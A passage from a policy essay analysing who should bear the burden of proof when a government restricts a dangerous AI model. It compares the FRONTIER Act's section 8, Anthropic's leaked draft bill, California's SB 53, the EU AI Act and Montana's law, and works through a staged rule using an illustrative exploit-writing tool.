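If the developer asks for a hearing, the Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the provisional order. The bill doesn't define the phrase. In American procurement rules, it is the standard for suspending a government contractor suspected of wrongdoing, and it means enough information for a reasonable belief. In a 1972 contracting case, *Horne Brothers v. Laird*, the D.C. Circuit compared it to probable cause for an arrest. The same court would hear appeals under section 8, so it might well adopt that meaning.

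The Secretary would then have a fairly light burden. If probable cause means about 40 percent confidence, the Secretary could win while thinking the model probably presents no catastrophic risk. The Secretary also has to prove only a "foreseeable and material risk", not that an attack is likely. Such a light burden is defensible for a short, narrow order, but harder to defend for taking a whole model away from its users.

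For the hearing, the Secretary would have to give the developer all the information behind the order, which Anthropic didn't have in June. But the Secretary, or an officer the Secretary chooses, would also run the hearing and decide who wins. A developer would get no hearing if it missed the ten-day deadline or wanted to contest a renewal. After the first few weeks, the Secretary would still have to give written reasons but would no longer have to prove them at a hearing.

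Another clause gives the Secretary an odd incentive not to publish methods for measuring the risk. If the department has published any, the Secretary must apply them and attach the results to the finding. Otherwise, the Secretary doesn't have to produce a technical assessment.

A federal district court in Washington can reject a final order only if the order is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", or otherwise unlawful. The judge therefore decides whether the Secretary had reasonable grounds, not whether the model is dangerous. Filing a lawsuit doesn't suspend the order, but the court can.

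No court can review a provisional order until a final one replaces it, except on constitutional grounds. If a provisional order lapses or the Secretary withdraws it, a court may never consider whether the evidence supported it. The June controls lasted 18 days, so under section 8 the Secretary could have imposed the same shutdown without a court reviewing the evidence. Commerce would at least have had to give Anthropic its reasons and conditions in writing and send Congress a copy of the order within three days.

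Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The section is meant to prevent another improvised shutdown, but it applies only when catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the reason for a restriction. In June, the Commerce Department's stated legal ground was that foreign military intelligence might get the models. An administration that wanted to avoid hearings could give that reason again, and a court would have to decide whether it was the real one.

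### Getting the capability back

A developer can apply to the Secretary at any time to have an order lifted. The Secretary must lift it if the developer has met the conditions in it, or if the model would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk without the order.

The bill doesn't assign the burden of proof for these applications. In practice the developer would bear it, because the order stays in force unless the Secretary grants the application. If tests of a new filter are inconclusive, the developer loses. The Secretary can also quickly reject a repeat application with no new facts.

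This arrangement is less harsh than it looks, because a final order lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding. The developer bears the burden only between renewals, and the Secretary must justify the restriction again at each one. It is reasonable to ask a developer to show that its repair works, since it built the repair and can test it. But the bill should state who bears the burden and what standard of proof applies. The Secretary has 14 days to answer an application, but the bill sets no consequence for a late answer.

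### Anthropic's draft would put a judge first

Anthropic published a framework for AI law on June 10, two days before the shutdown. Quartz (2026) reported that the framework called for mandatory independent tests of the most powerful models, with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of FRONTIER's. It would also let the government block or delay releases that posed catastrophic risks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares this to aviation regulation, in which the government can stop or reverse a deployment that fails its tests. OpenAI's rival proposal, published eight days before Anthropic's, gave the outside evaluator no power to block anything.

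The draft bill that Politico published on October 16 kept a power to block models but required a federal court's approval to use it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes the trigger as a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to petition the court and make the case itself.

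Under Anthropic's draft, the court would then decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the independent evaluators, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. An evaluator's warning would therefore not be enough to stop a release. Under section 8, by contrast, the judge would largely defer to the Secretary.

The draft would also require the court to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry" and pointed out that it doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on. This is a strong criticism. In the terms of the threshold formula, the draft makes the judge weigh B, the benefit that people lose, but not H, the harm that a dangerous model would do. Anthropic could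 reply that no judge would forget H, since the trigger already requires a catastrophe. But a judge has to compare B and H to know how much evidence is enough.

Critics also attacked the draft for letting evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The FRONTIER Act would require the government to license them. Anthropic (2026) had itself listed evaluator licensing in its June framework as something federal law might include. Weak evaluators would make the court's high standard even harder to meet, since Commerce would probably depend on them for much of its evidence.

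Hashim grants that some parts of the draft improve on FRONTIER, such as the provisions on companies' security and on AI systems that automate AI research.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the critics in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino said that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, so courts should apply "a meaningful standard". But he agreed that the standard shouldn't be so strict that the government could never meet it in a real emergency. He compared the process to the way courts handle urgent workplace dangers.

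In an American workplace emergency, the labour secretary has to petition a federal court, which can issue a temporary order before the employer has heard about the case. Mowshowitz thinks this amounts to acting first and arguing later, with the court step as a "fig leaf". He wants a rule for AI that openly allows acting first, because some mistakes with advanced AI would be permanent. He takes the risk of abuse seriously and would let developers challenge an order quickly in court.

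Mowshowitz is right that the Secretary should be able to act first, at least for a short restriction on a hosted model, where a mistaken order is easy to reverse. Anthropic has the better argument about who should judge the evidence afterwards. After what happened in June, the company had good reason to distrust a process in which the same official brings the case and decides it. A law could let the Secretary act first and still require a judge to review the evidence a few weeks later, without deferring to the Secretary.

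It is unclear whether the draft would have prevented a repeat of what happened in June. Stanciuc reports that it bars any other agency or official from suspending a model, but Cimino said it "doesn't replace" export controls. If Cimino is right, the government could avoid the court by sending another letter like the one Anthropic received.

### Where the two proposals stand

Neither proposal is law. In early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and there is no sign of a committee vote since. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

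Nobody has introduced Anthropic's draft. Cimino called its language on overriding state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, but promised only further discussion of blocking models. In December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he hadn't read the draft and that his team had gone further than it was supposed to, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He said the company's position on regulation hadn't changed.

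Both texts would override state laws on the risks of advanced AI, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Anthropic's draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. If Congress set the burden of proof too high, no state could correct the mistake.

*Congress moves at tech pace* criticizes the FRONTIER Act for leaving out the whistleblower protections in an earlier proposal. Employees could report a danger to the government, but the bill wouldn't protect their jobs. This matters for the burden of proof because a company's own staff may be the only people who know that a test went badly.

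### Rules that don't wait for an emergency

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Developers don't have to persuade anyone that a model is safe, and the law doesn't let anybody block a release. Anthropic endorsed the bill, arguing that without such rules, competition could push companies to cut back their own safety work.

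SB 53 is a sensible first law. It places no burden on users, and it gives a later regulator something to work with. But each company still chooses its own thresholds, and an official who reads a frightening report can do little about it under the law.

The EU's AI Act goes further by presuming that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", so its developer must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The developer can rebut the presumption with "sufficiently substantiated arguments". If the arguments are inconclusive, the duties apply. It is fair to put this burden on the developer, who only has to do more work if the rebuttal fails and can still sell the model. The European Commission can also tell a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

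The Institute for Law & AI notes that the Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice that OpenAI and others have signed are not binding, although they are the most authoritative interpretation of the Act until a court rules. A developer that follows them has good evidence that it complied with the Act, but no guarantee.

For some products, the EU has left almost nothing to prove. The AI Act has banned "nudification" apps since December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. Legislators decided that the harm from the whole category outweighs the benefit. An enforcer has to show that an app falls under the ban, not that it has hurt anyone, and the maker can't avoid the ban by showing that most customers behaved well.

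The threshold formula supports a ban on apps that make fake nudes of strangers. People would lose almost nothing without them, so B is close to zero and so is the amount of evidence needed. By the same reasoning, a ban on finding software flaws would be a mistake, because defenders would lose so much. General image editors are harder to judge, because an editor that can produce a fake nude also has thousands of harmless uses.

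Montana's law puts a heavy burden on the government. Any state or local restriction on people's lawful use of computing must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling public interest. American courts use a similar test for laws that limit fundamental rights. An official who wanted to restrict the pump-controller tool would have to show that the restriction was needed and that no milder one would work. Because the two trials in that example gave mixed evidence, the official would almost certainly lose.

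The law names some compelling interests, such as protecting people from harmful deepfakes, so the government doesn't always have to prove that its interest is compelling. It also doesn't bind federal officials. But it applies the same demanding test to restrictions on a homework helper and on a model that could help somebody make a virus. The Wingspread Statement makes the opposite mistake, because it would require the developer to justify both.

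In Britain, the House of Commons business committee took up two of these issues in its November 2026 report, *Guardrails for growth*: safety evidence before a model's release, and a power to stop deployment. The two belong together because a regulator can't use such a power well if it first sees the developer's tests after something has gone wrong, and developers will take a duty to submit evidence less seriously if nobody can act on it. The government is free to reject the committee's recommendations.

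### A staged rule for the pump-controller tool

A legislature doesn't have to choose one burden of proof for the whole life of a dispute. It could let the regulator act quickly on limited evidence, then make the regulator justify the restriction, and finally make the developer prove that its repair works. Suppose the company behind the pump-controller tool offers it to the public as a hosted service, and the disputed capability is writing exploits. (All the numbers in this example are illustrative.)

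| Stage | Who must prove what | If the proof falls short |
|---|---|---|
| First 30 days | The regulator must have credible evidence of danger that its own staff have reproduced | The capability stays on |
| Next 90 days | The regulator must show a judge that the capability more likely than not adds a significant risk | The capability comes back |
| Restoration | The developer must show that its repair keeps the added risk below a limit set in the order | The capability stays off until the order expires |

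A security firm reports that the tool wrote a working attack on a common pump controller for someone with no connection to a water utility. The regulator's engineers reproduce the result the next day. The regulator orders the company to stop the tool from writing exploits for the general public. Vetted utilities keep full access, and everyone else can still use the tool to find and repair flaws.

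The earlier figures were $1 billion of harm a year if the capability is dangerous and $50 million of good a year if it is safe. At those rates, a 30-day order that turns off a safe capability costs about $4 million, while leaving a dangerous one on for the same period costs about $82 million. The threshold for restricting the capability is still a 4.8 percent chance that it is dangerous, but a short order limits the cost of a mistake while better evidence comes in.

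Officials could abuse this stage by issuing one short order after another. The FRONTIER Act's rule against repeat orders on the same facts would deal with this. Officials could also threaten an order to win concessions on something else, so the law should forbid any condition that doesn't reduce the risk named in the order. A competitor could submit an exaggerated report, so the regulator's own staff should have to reproduce the result. That takes skilled people, and *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* argues that the bill does little to set up the office that would need to employ them.

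During the 30 days, the regulator runs a larger trial with three groups of 100 novices. In the group using the tool, 24 take over a mock pumping station, compared with 14 in the group using the best rival product and 12 in the group using neither. If the tool and its rival were equally useful, the tool would lead by ten or more by chance only about 4 percent of the time. The regulator takes these results to a judge, who doesn't defer to the regulator and considers the harm of a mistake in either direction. The judge extends the order for 90 days.

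A regulator could cheat by comparing the tool with a weak rival, or by relying on secret evidence that the company can't answer. The company should have a say in choosing the comparison before the trial starts. If some evidence must stay secret, the judge could let a lawyer with a security clearance challenge it on the company's behalf. The company might also hand over its logs late to make the deadline pass, so the judge should be able to extend the deadline by any days the company wasted.

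The company then builds a filter. The order allows the tool to add no more than two successful attacks a year. The tool would add ten without a filter, so the filter has to stop at least 80 percent of intruders. Independent testers make 100 separate attempts to get help with an attack, and the filter passes if no more than 13 succeed. A filter that lets 20 percent of attempts through has slightly less than a 5 percent chance of passing. One that lets through 10 percent has about an 88 percent chance, so a good filter will usually pass on the first try.

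The company could abuse the test by taking it repeatedly. If it submitted ten slightly different filters that each let through 20 percent, it would have about a 38 percent chance of at least one passing. The regulator should count every attempt and demand a better score after a failure. The company could also move the exploit-writing skill into another product, so the order should cover that skill in any of the company's products, much as a FRONTIER order covers modified versions of the same model.

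The regulator will be tempted to keep adding demands, so the order should state the test and the passing score from the start. The capability should come back automatically if the regulator hasn't answered within 14 days of receiving the results. The test can't show what will happen if somebody later posts a jailbreak that anyone can use, so the company should have to log suspicious requests and switch exploit-writing off again whenever such a jailbreak goes unfixed for too long.

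This sequence works only while the company runs the tool on its own computers. A 30-day order would achieve very little after the weights are published, so a company that plans to publish them should have to give the regulator notice, hand over its tests and prove its case before anyone can download the model. The regulator should have a deadline for answering, because otherwise it could block publication indefinitely by never deciding.
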